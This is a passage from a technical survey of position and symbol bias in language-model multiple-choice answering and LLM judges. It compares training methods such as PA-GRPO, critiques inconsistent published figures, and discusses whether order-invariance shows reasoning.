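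Rewarding consistency has more effect when a judge compares pairs of answers. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p$ in one order, and the consistency reward has weight $w$. In the other order, a right verdict earns $1 + w(2p - 1)$ on average, and a wrong one earns the negative of that amount. Training therefore favours the right verdict when this expression is positive. At $w = 1$, it is positive unless the judge is always wrong in the first order. At $w = 2$, it is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, and below that, training makes the judge more likely to give the wrong verdict.

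Zheng and colleagues tried all three weights with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Accuracy, $w = 0.5$ | Accuracy, $w = 1$ | Accuracy, $w = 2$ | Consistency, $w = 0.5$ | Consistency, $w = 1$ | Consistency, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.0% | 77.6% | 76.5% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| JudgeBench | 56.5% | 57.1% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 58.3% | 55.9% |
| PreferenceBench | 85.3% | 86.2% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
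| RewardBench | 70.7% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 80.9% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| GPQA | 32.1% | 32.1% | 31.4% | 56.6% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.4% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| TinyMMLU | 67.1% | 67.9% | 66.4% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 80.1% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy on all seven tests, by about 0.9 points on average. This fits the calculation, although each drop is small enough to be noise. Consistency rose on only three tests, though the extra weight should have raised it. Increasing the weight from 0.5 to 1 raised consistency on all seven tests and left accuracy about the same, so the default of 1 seems reasonable.

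The choice of training questions probably made the conflict milder, since the untrained Llama model had answered all of them inconsistently. A model that judges a pair inconsistently is right in exactly one of the two orders, so Llama can't have started out wrong in both orders on many of the training pairs. The same questions gave less protection to the Qwen models, which may have been wrong in both orders on some of them. A high weight could do more harm on ordinary data that hasn't been filtered this way.

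### How much PA-GRPO adds to plain GRPO

Zheng and colleagues also trained the same models with plain GRPO, using the same data and budget and treating each option order as a separate prompt. Each cell shows the percentage for plain GRPO, then for PA-GRPO.

| Test | Llama-8B, accuracy | Llama-8B, consistency | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, consistency | Qwen3-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-32B, consistency |
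|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 75.7 → 77.6 | 80.6 → 88.0 | 78.1 → 78.8 | 82.5 → 86.4 | 81.0 → 81.4 | 90.6 → 91.6 |
| JudgeBench | 48.2 → 57.1 | 56.1 → 58.3 | 50.4 → 60.1 | 62.6 → 70.0 | 61.4 → 59.4 | 74.2 → 75.2 |
| PreferenceBench | 82.2 → 86.2 | 85.1 → 87.2 | 82.9 → 88.9 | 77.3 → 89.6 | 89.1 → 90.2 | 90.3 → 92.1 |
| RewardBench | 70.9 → 71.0 | 76.9 → 82.7 | 86.8 → 84.4 | 86.7 → 88.9 | 88.2 → 90.5 | 91.4 → 92.1 |
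| GPQA | 29.5 → 32.1 | 55.6 → 57.2 | 40.4 → 42.3 | 63.2 → 72.4 | 53.2 → 54.1 | 74.3 → 75.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.0 → 89.3 | 92.1 → 92.9 | 94.6 → 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.5 | 95.3 → 96.0 | 98.1 → 98.3 |
| TinyMMLU | 67.3 → 67.9 | 77.9 → 81.9 | 56.6 → 73.2 | 83.7 → 88.6 | 85.2 → 86.8 | 91.4 → 91.8 |

PA-GRPO was more consistent in all 21 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its average lead in consistency was 3.4 points for the Llama model, 5.7 for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 for Qwen3-32B. A gain of less than one point is small for the added complexity, so the method seems worthwhile mainly for smaller models.

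Plain GRPO's high consistency also shows that permutation-blindness hinders training less in practice than in the extreme example. The sampled answers evidently varied enough within each order for the model to learn from them. Plain GRPO worked even on data that Zheng and colleagues had selected for order-dependent answers.

They tested PA-GRPO's two additions separately on the Llama model:

| Consistency | Plain GRPO | With agreement reward | With comparison across orders | With both |
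|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80.6% | 83.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 56.1% | 56.5% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 85.1% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 76.9% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 55.6% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 77.9% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 81.9% |

The agreement reward alone raised average consistency by 1.1 points, and the comparison across orders alone raised it by 1.3. Together they raised it by 3.4 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. The agreement reward alone lowered accuracy on five of the seven tests, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, while the comparison across orders raised it on six.

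Adding the agreement reward to the comparison across orders improved consistency by an average of 2.9 points on the judging tests and 1.1 points on the four-option tests. Most of the four-option gain came from TinyMMLU, where the 2.5-point improvement corresponds to two or three questions. The four-option results are roughly what we would expect if the agreement reward has little effect on such questions.

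The comparison across orders is harder to reconcile with J4R. Xu and colleagues found it almost useless without a second comparison within each order, whereas Zheng and colleagues used it alone and beat plain GRPO on six of seven tests. The two teams used different starting models, rewards and data. Nobody seems to have added the comparison within each order to PA-GRPO, although it would require no extra samples.

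### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

PA-GRPO's headline results for Llama overstate what the training achieved. The untrained model answered directly, while the trained one reasoned step by step before answering. Zheng and colleagues also report the two missing combinations:

| Consistency | Untrained, direct | Untrained, reasoning | Trained, direct | Trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
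| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 68.2% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% | 61.3% | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% | 76.2% | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 53.9% | 54.1% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 74.3% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

In the headline comparison, consistency on MT-Bench rose from 25.2% for the untrained model without reasoning to 88.0% for the PA-GRPO model with reasoning. Asking the untrained model to reason already brought it to 68.2%, so more than two thirds of the apparent gain required no training. Averaged over all seven tests, the PA-GRPO model reached 78.3%, compared with 43.6% for the untrained model without reasoning and 66.7% with it. Plain GRPO, whose published output also contains reasoning, averaged 74.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore added 8.2 points over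 the untrained model with reasoning, and PA-GRPO's additions added another 3.4.

Training helps much more when the models answer directly, without reasoning, raising average consistency from 43.6% to 74.9%. The trained model answering directly was also more consistent than the untrained model with reasoning on all seven tests, though by only 0.2 points on GPQA. Training and reasoning evidently remove much of the same inconsistency, so each adds less when the other is already used. For someone who needs many quick verdicts, the trained model's direct answers are the most useful result in the paper. Zheng and colleagues don't report direct answers from the model trained with plain GRPO, so it is unclear whether this improvement requires PA-GRPO's additions.

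### Figures that cannot all be right

The impossible accuracy printed for PIF on JudgeBench is not the only one in these results. For the PA-GRPO Llama model on the same test, consistent accuracy is 32.4% and consistency is 58.3%, so by the rule for pairs the highest possible accuracy is

$$32.4 + \frac{100 - 58.3}{2} \approx 53.3$$

The reported accuracy is 57.1%. If the other two figures are right, the gain over plain GRPO is at most 5.1 points, not 8.9. Averaging over three runs can't explain the discrepancy, because the limit holds for averages too. Perhaps the evaluation program treated answers without a readable verdict differently for different measures.

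The same model's results on the other three judging tests fit the rule to within 0.1 points, so the problem doesn't affect the whole table. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy on JudgeBench is 3.4 to 9.5 points too high in all seven rows. On MT-Bench, its accuracies with plain GRPO and PA-GRPO are both more than 2 points too high.

One error makes plain GRPO look worse than it is. On TinyMMLU, Qwen3-8B trained with plain GRPO has a reported consistency of 83.7%, consistent accuracy of 76.0% and accuracy of 56.6%. Questions with a wrong favourite can contribute at most 24 points to consistency, so at least 59.7 points must come from orders in which the model picked the right content. Accuracy should therefore be at least 59.7%, and PA-GRPO's apparent lead of 16.6 points on this test is too large. Consistency is a safer basis for comparing the methods because its pattern is regular across models and tests,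 but these errors weaken confidence in the whole table.

### Later training of judges

Rewards for consistent answers have not become standard. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (February 2026) train one model to write criteria and another to judge two answers by them. They train the judge with GRPO and reward it only for a correct verdict and the right format. They shuffle the order of the answers during training to counter position bias, and report that this helps greatly.

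However, the researchers still run the judge on each pair in both orders, because they don't rely on it being order-invariant. When the judge supplies rewards for training another model, the reward is the average of the two verdicts. When it selects pairs for preference training, the researchers keep only those with the same verdict both times. This doubles the number of runs, which training for consistency is supposed to avoid.

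In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Hong, Yu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts as the dominant way to train judges. ("Position" in the title means a token's place in the judge's output, not the order of the answers.) They object that this training gives every token in the output the same credit, so the judge gets no separate signal about which criteria it should have used.

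Their alternative uses the short explanations that people often write when they choose the better of two answers. A copy of the model that sees the explanation acts as the teacher, and a student that doesn't see it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. On the more subjective kinds of judgement they tested, this method scored 2 to 9 points higher than reinforcement learning on verdicts.

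The objection applies equally to J1, EIS-GRPO and PA-GRPO. If a judge reasons for 500 tokens and then changes its verdict because of the order, all 500 tokens get the same low reward, regardless of which part of the reasoning the order affected.

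## Whether the learned invariance carries over to changes not trained on

Most of the training methods so far practise the same kind of reordering, in which the contents move while the letters still run A, B, C, D down the page. A model that becomes stable under this change may have learned order-invariance in general, or only stability under this one change. The planet question shows the alternatives:

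| Line | Original | Symbols alone | Order alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Mars | B. Mars | B. Jupiter | A. Jupiter |
| 2 | B. Jupiter | C. Jupiter | C. Venus | B. Venus |
| 3 | C. Venus | D. Venus | D. Saturn | C. Saturn |
| 4 | D. Saturn | A. Saturn | A. Mars | D. Mars |
| Right output | B | C | B | A |

The usual reordering, in the last column, changes both symbols and order, so A is always on the first line. Ok and colleagues therefore treat letter and position as the same thing, and nothing in this training requires a model to separate them. The model could learn to find the line with the right content and output the letter that normally belongs to that line, without reading the letter printed there. This gives the right answer in the last column, but in the "symbols alone" column it gives B, which now stands for Mars.

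Models may already contain something like this shortcut. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe earlier research on "correct letter heads", attention heads that promote the right symbol based on its position in the sequence of symbols. These heads did not behave quite the same way with symbols other than A to D.

### Separating symbols from order after PA-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after PA-GRPO, which had trained it on joint changes only.

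| Test | Consistency, both | Consistency, symbols alone | Consistency, order alone | Accuracy, both | Accuracy, symbols alone | Accuracy, order alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 77.6% | 76.7% | 77.4% |
| JudgeBench | 58.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 86.2% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 82.7% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 71.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
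| GPQA | 57.2% | 67.2% | 65.0% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 27.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.9% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 89.3% | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 81.9% | 83.8% | 80.5% | 67.9% | 63.5% | 64.3% |

The trained judge performs about equally well under all three changes on MT-Bench and RewardBench, but not on PreferenceBench. The layouts used in each test explain the difference. If every test includes the original layout, the joint test consists of two layouts with A above B, while the other two tests each pair the original with a layout that has B above A.

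In the joint test, the judge was right in both orders on 79.8% of pairs and changed its verdict on 12.8%, so its accuracy on the original layout must lie between 79.8% and 92.6%. The symbols-only average was 74.9%, so its accuracy with B above A must lie between 57.2% and 70.0%. The order-only test gives almost the same range, 55.8% to 68.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge lost much of its ability on this test when the letters were out of their usual order. But it can't have relied on the shortcut every time, because it would have been wrong on most of these pairs.

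JudgeBench shows a different weakness, which is mostly position bias. The judge kept its verdict on 79.0% of pairs when only the symbols changed, but on 45.5% when only the order changed. This gap is more reliable than any comparison with the joint figure of 58.3%, because the joint results for this test include the impossible accuracy discussed earlier.

Consistency alone is misleading in the four-option tests because changing only the symbols or only the order hides one of the two biases. A model that always picks the first line is 100% consistent when only the symbols change, since the content of that line stays the same, and a model that always outputs A is 100% consistent when only the order changes. The 95.6% consistency on ARC-Challenge under symbol changes is therefore weak evidence by itself. The model repeated wrong answers more often than under joint changes. Its accuracy was 8.6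 points lower, and its most frequent choice was right on 81.3% of questions instead of 92.6%.

Some of this loss could come from where the benchmark places its right answers. Changing only the symbols leaves each right answer on its original line, and changing only the order leaves it with its original letter, so if the original placement is uneven, it affects accuracy. This may be why GPQA accuracy under symbol changes is 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The joint test avoids this problem by covering all 24 orders.

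These results show that a model can be stable under joint changes and unstable under either change alone. They don't show how much of the training carried over, because Zheng and colleagues did not publish this decomposition for the untrained model. With reasoning, the untrained Llama had a consistency of 61.3% on PreferenceBench under joint changes. If its consistency under symbol changes alone was also about 60%, training added almost nothing there. If it was 40%, the training carried over well, and if it was 80%, the training did harm. The decomposition is also missing for plain GRPO and for the two Qwen models, so we can't tell whether PA-GRPO's additions affect how well the training carries over.

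One remedy, which Zheng and colleagues did not try, is to vary each answer's letter and line independently during training. A pair of answers then requires four layouts instead of two. Four answers have 24 × 24 = 576 possible layouts, from which a program could draw a few at random.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the trained model with a rewritten prompt. The spread of accuracy across letters rose from 1.9 to 2.5 points on MT-Bench and from 1.2 to 2.2 on GPQA, and fell slightly on three of the seven tests. The untrained model's spread on MT-Bench was 36.4 points with the old prompt, so the training's effect evidently does not depend on the prompt's exact wording. But the new prompt also includes an instruction for the judge to ignore the order and labels of the answers, which might reduce the bias by itself, and they did not report the untrained model's results with this prompt.

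### Other symbols and longer lists

Training can reduce symbol bias in two ways. It can weaken the model's preference for the token A, which would not help with a list numbered 1 to 4. Or it can improve symbol binding, the model's ability to find the symbol that belongs to its chosen content, which should help with any symbols. Testing a trained model on unfamiliar symbols would distinguish between the two, and would test symbol binding better than reshuffling A to D again.

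In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) show how much the symbols affect models without such training. They replaced A–D with other sets of symbols and kept the questions, option contents and order the same. The table gives accuracy on RACE-Middle, a set of English reading questions.

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.9% | 26.0% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
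| LLaMA2-13B | 65.2% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 83.8% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.5% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.4% | 54.5% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

Across five models and three benchmarks, Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy gap of about 10 points between the best and worst symbol sets, though the accuracies they list give 11.8. Roman numerals cause most of the gap, which averages only 3.6 points without them. Yang and colleagues suspect that models confuse "i" with the English pronoun. Models evidently bind some symbols to options less reliably than others, but most of the evidence comes from Roman numerals.

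To find the components involved, they used path patching. They ran a model on a question with one symbol set, replaced the output of a single attention head with its output for the same question under another set, and measured how much the right answer's score changed. In LLaMA2-7B, only a few heads had a large effect, nearly all between layers 15 and 25. The two with the strongest effects attended almost entirely to the option symbols, while heads with weak effects spread their attention over the question and the option contents.

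Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to these heads. Patching alone can't show this, because any head that passes the answer's symbol to the output would also respond to a change of symbols. Switching off the 32 strongest heads gives better evidence. On MMLU, this raised accuracy with Roman numerals from 25.5% to 32.5% and lowered it with A–D from 36.5% to 34.5%, and the gap between the best and worst symbol sets halved. The heads thus contribute to the bias but also help the model answer correctly.

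Steering the heads worked better than removing them. On MMLU, it cut the gap from 13.6 points to 3.7 without lowering accuracy for any symbol set. But Yang and colleagues computed the correction from questions with the same four symbol sets, so this doesn't show that it works for new ones. They concede that nobody can estimate a correction for every possible symbol, and recommend addressing the problem in pre-training.

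Other research finds that models handle some symbols better than others. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, accuracy with a symbol set correlates at 0.93 with how decisively certain heads attend to its symbols. *ABCD* (2026) suggests avoiding symbols with a meaning of their own, such as X, which often marks a wrong answer. Some evidence suggests a more general mechanism. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found a head in LLaMA2-7B that picked out the right option about equally well with every symbol set tried, though another head failed abruptly with some of them. In newer Llama models, more heads stayed accurate as the list grew longer. Training might strengthen such heads, but nobody has tested this.

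No published test of PIF, reordered copies or PA-GRPO seems to use symbols absent from training. Xue and colleagues built PIF's negatives from each question's own symbols, and Zheng and colleagues used only A and B for pairs and A to D for questions. Bunn and colleagues came closest by training OLMo-1B on four-option questions and testing it on questions with ten colours as options, so the letters E to J were presumably new to it. Most of the skill carried over, but they measured only accuracy. One of the adapters trained with the PBM loss fell almost to chance accuracy on eight-option questions, although those were also about a different subject. Set-Based Prompting avoids the issue because its options have no symbols and its guarantee covers lists of any length.

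### Where models put the right answer when writing questions

A model that chooses well from a list of options may still favour certain positions for the right answer when it writes the list itself. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write four-option questions on five school subjects and on news articles. On the school subjects, every model spread the right answers unevenly across the four positions. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C, while almost all the models used D too rarely.

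The bias score adds up how far each letter's share of the right answers is from 25%. Half the score is the share of right answers that would have to move to another letter to make the distribution even. That share is about a third for Gemini 3 Pro, just over a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about a ninth for the older Mistral-7B, so stronger models do not necessarily have a more even distribution.

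Removing the letters made the models put the right answer first even more often when writing questions. It had reduced the bias when GPT-3.5-turbo answered existing questions, so the two behaviours don't seem to share a simple cause. Asking the models to spread the right answers evenly across positions helped those that reason at length much more than the small ones.

Tang and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict the position of the right answer better than chance from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written any options. They then edited the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 200 questions for which it had put the right answer at A. The best edit moved the answer to B in 22% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for strong edits in random directions. Some edits also changed the question, for example from the largest desert to the largest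 continent, so the signal for position is not fully separate from the content.

Nobody has measured whether PIF, PA-GRPO or any similar training changes models' habit of putting the correct answer under some letters more often than others when they write questions. There is little reason to expect it to, because those methods always give the model the options and reward only its choice among them. A program can shuffle the options after the model has written them. Without that step, the uneven answer letters would make the questions poor training data.

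### Reward models

Reward models give responses numerical scores, which developers use to train chatbots. Whitehouse and colleagues' separate scorer avoided order effects because its prompt contained only one answer, but a reward model may have to score an answer to a question that lists several options. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer through positions A to D and found position bias in all five reward models they tested. Results differed by 2% to 28% across positions. An older model strongly favoured the last option, and the newer ones each favoured at least one position. The bias also appeared when the options were listed in running text, separated by commas.

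Their correction needs no retraining. They take the average hidden states of two contrasting groups of examples and use the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from each hidden state $h$ before the model computes its score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This significantly reduced the differences between positions in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether chatbots pick up the bias from the reward models that train them. If they do, later training with such a reward model could undo some of the order-invariance a model had learned.

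### Predicting which verdicts will flip

A judge's hidden state also contains information about whether its verdict depends on the order of the answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four judges not trained against order bias compare 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. They recorded the hidden state just before the verdict in one order, and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether swapping the answers would change the verdict.

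AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to one that doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. For every judge, it beat a combination of simpler signals, including stated confidence and the difference between the two letters' scores. Without refitting, the same probes reached 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench, so the signal is not specific to one set of pairs. These results show that information about which pairs flip is present, but not that the judge uses it.

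The untrained Llama judge in this experiment changed its verdict on 40.3% of JudgeBench pairs, about as often as the PA-GRPO version did in Zheng and colleagues' joint test (41.7%). The prompts differed, and Shaik and colleagues kept only pairs with readable verdicts from all four judges, so the comparison is rough. The prompt and the handling of unreadable answers may affect results on this test as much as the training does.

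Running the probe before and after training would show whether the pairs it flags as risky become stable, and whether they stay stable when only the symbols or only the order changes. A weaker probe signal after training would be hard to interpret, because training can also move the information to a different direction in the hidden state. Researchers would need to fit a new probe to the trained judge before concluding that the judge had lost its sensitivity.

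## Whether an order-invariant model is reasoning

Suppose that training has succeeded, and a model now chooses the same content whatever the order and symbols. It is tempting to conclude that the model reasons its way from the question to its answer. The argument has two premises:

1. A model that reasons from the question to the right content ignores the order and symbols of the options.
2. The trained model ignores them.

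The argument's conclusion is that the trained model reasons. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) makes nearly the same claim about a method of testing. The method estimates which positions a model favours by giving it prompts without content, then puts the right answers mostly in positions the model rarely picks. It also keeps the most similar wrong option away from the right one. The paper says that a model tested this way "must instead rely solely on genuine language understanding".

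A model can ignore order without reasoning, so order invariance doesn't show that a model is reasoning. For example, a model that always picks the longest option would answer the planet question correctly, choosing Jupiter over Mars, Venus and Saturn in all 24 orders. It would also choose Jupiter in all 24 orders if asked which of the four planets is the smallest, which is wrong. As long as no two options are the same length, its $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ is zero and its PPA is 100% on any test.

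An order-invariant model's choice $z$ depends only on the question $q$ and the unordered set of contents:

$$z = f(q, \{a_1, \ldots, a_K\})$$

Nothing in this definition requires $f$ to use $q$, and the longest-option model doesn't.

Training for consistency would not correct this model either. In PA-GRPO, all 40 of its answers to a question would choose the same content and earn the same main reward, so none would have an advantage over the others. Zheng and colleagues also trained only on questions where Llama's answer changed with the order, which excluded any it answered using a stable surface cue.

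A model that always picks the longest option is order-invariant without reasoning, but its accuracy would usually be poor. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found that this rule correctly answered 27.8% of 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Order-invariance combined with high accuracy is better evidence of reasoning, but a model can also achieve both by using subtler cues than length.

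### What order-invariance rules out

If a model's choice follows from the question and the contents of the options, reordering the options can't change it. When the choice does change, something else must have decided at least one of the answers. Training that stops these changes removes a known fault and makes it less likely that the model got a right answer only because it happened to have a letter the model favors. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when Jeong and colleagues put the right answers only in positions the model seldom picked.

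However, a model may still have reasoned about a question even if its answer changes when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues found that these changes are concentrated on questions where two options are almost equally probable. A careful person who can't decide between two options also has to break the tie somehow, and choosing the first is no worse than choosing at random.

Order-invariance is also weaker evidence of reasoning after a model has been trained for it, because the training already explains why the model's answers stay the same when the options are reordered. Without that training, stability is a by-product of how the model answers, and reasoning is one possible explanation.

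### Consistent but wrong

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how much consistency and correctness can differ. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

| Llama on GPQA | Consistency | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answers | 40.0% | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| Untrained, step-by-step reasoning | 53.9% | 24.5% | 26.6% |
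| PA-GRPO, direct answers | 54.1% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

With direct answers, training raised consistency by 14.1 points and accuracy by 3.7. The trained model's most frequent choice was still wrong on more than two thirds of the questions. At most 31.0 points of its consistency can come from orders in which it picked the right content, so at least 23.1 points come from picking the same wrong content repeatedly.

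Asking the untrained model to reason step by step made it almost as consistent as the trained one, but its accuracy fell slightly below chance. The reasoning evidently helped the model answer consistently but not correctly.

The gain in correctness was larger on the easier ARC-Challenge, where, with direct answers, PA-GRPO raised accuracy from 73.0% to 86.5% and consistent accuracy from 78.9% to 88.7%. A fixed preference for a letter has little effect on consistent accuracy, so the training probably did more than remove such a preference. It may have improved the model's reasoning, made it better at the format, or taught it to use cues in the wording of the options. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change something other than the order of the options.

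### Hiding the question

One way to test whether a model is reasoning is to show it the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four open models on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Their prompts included solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model clearly beat a baseline that always gives the most common letter. LLaMA-2 70B did best on HellaSwag, with 58.5% accuracy. Humans wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model generated the wrong ones, so the models may have identified the right endings by their style.

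Memorisation of the test questions doesn't seem to explain these results. Balepur and colleagues also gave the models each question with four identical or four empty options, so that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could answer. The models rarely beat the baseline.

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have inferred the question from the options rather than used a crude cue. Balepur and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing question and then answer its own guess. They examined 43 ARC cases in which it picked the right option and had written a question that the options could answer. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original, although the wording was never identical. Working out a question from its possible answers takes some reasoning, though not the kind the test is meant to measure.

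Newer models can sometimes answer professional exam questions from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of the Ukrainian questions in eight random orders, with the questions hidden. It chose the correct option 38.3% of the time. On 1,419 questions it was correct in all eight orders, whereas guessing would achieve this on fewer than one.

Someone who knows the law can sometimes pick the right option from its wording. One question asks what children under 14 may do independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions", which isn't a legal phrase. Matching exact wording usually isn't enough, though, since searching Ukrainian legislation for each option's opening words found the right answer only 12.8% of the time.

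Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could answer from the options alone. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% without seeing the questions. Filtering a test with one model therefore doesn't stop a stronger model from answering many of the remaining questions from the options alone.

To check that these scores didn't come from a favourite letter, Ovcharov used a version of the answer-moving test. Suppose a model picks letter $i$ a share $p_i$ of the time, whatever the contents. With all right answers at letter $i$, its accuracy is $p_i$, so its average over the four runs is

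$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\text{Acc}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i = 25\%.$$

When models see only the options, any accuracy above 25% must come from the options' contents. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 points above. Of the 18 models tested, 14 were within 3.1 points of chance, including Llama 3.1 8B, which chose A 92% of the time. Strongly preferring a letter and recognising right answers without the question are therefore separate problems, and correcting the first need not affect the second.

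Fine-tuning can teach a model to pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to do this. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 23% before the training and 10% for guessing. On MMLU, the trained model scored 39%. PIF and PA-GRPO both train on MMLU questions, and reordering the options doesn't remove any cues in their text that help a model answer this way.

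Chandak and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove models use these cues when they can see the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, reports that models are much more accurate on questions they can answer from the options alone. This could be because the models use the cues or because those questions are easier.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 Mini reasoned for longer, it became only slightly better at choosing the correct answer without seeing the question.

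### Replacing the right answer

A second kind of test keeps the question but removes the right option. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer to each of 100 questions from the medical test MedQA with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68, reasoning step by step.

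The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

An order-invariant model can fail this test badly, because it may have learned to recognise a familiar right answer without being able to reject the wrong ones. But Bedi and colleagues overstate the case when they say that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions. Choosing the best of four treatments only requires comparing them, while choosing "None of the other answers" requires ruling out every treatment listed. A model may also avoid that option because it is rarely right in ordinary tests. A useful control would replace a wrong option with the same phrase, to measure how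 often a model picks the phrase when it is wrong.

Surface cues can also help a model pass. If we replace Jupiter in the planet question with "None of the other answers", the longest-option model picks the new phrase and is right again.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) deletes the right option without replacing it, to study whether models decline to answer. This avoids the special phrase, but it also measures how willing a model is to break the expected format.

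### Removing the options

In a third kind of test, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer, so neither a preference for one letter nor a cue in the options can help it. Chandak and colleagues then use a second model to judge whether the written answer means the same as the reference answer, a method they call answer matching.

They checked answer matching on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can verify written answers, and measured agreement with that program using Scott's $\pi$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a small 1.7-billion-parameter model as the matcher, while multiple-choice marking of the same problems reached only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the tested model had picked the right option but could not produce the right answer on its own.

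Chandak and colleagues report that scores on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of GPQA's hardest questions, fell by more than 20% without the options, and that the best model scored 60%. They used only the 126 questions that two people judged clear enough to answer without options and to have a single right answer. This filter removed more than half of the questions across GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions, so the results don't represent the full tests.

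A higher score with options doesn't by itself reveal a shortcut, because options also allow guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among $m$ options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

This can be tried on figures from *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which tests models on stories about what one character believes another believes, first without options and then with seven options, one of which is "I don't know". In the table, a guessing model is assumed to pick at random among the other six.

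| Model and questions | Without options | Expected with guessing | With options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, all questions | 33% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B, all questions | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| Both models, shortcut-resistant questions | 10% | 25% | 24–29% |

Guessing could account for nearly all the improvement. The models still relied on the story. In about three quarters of their correct multiple-choice answers, the paragraph that settles the question had more influence than any other.

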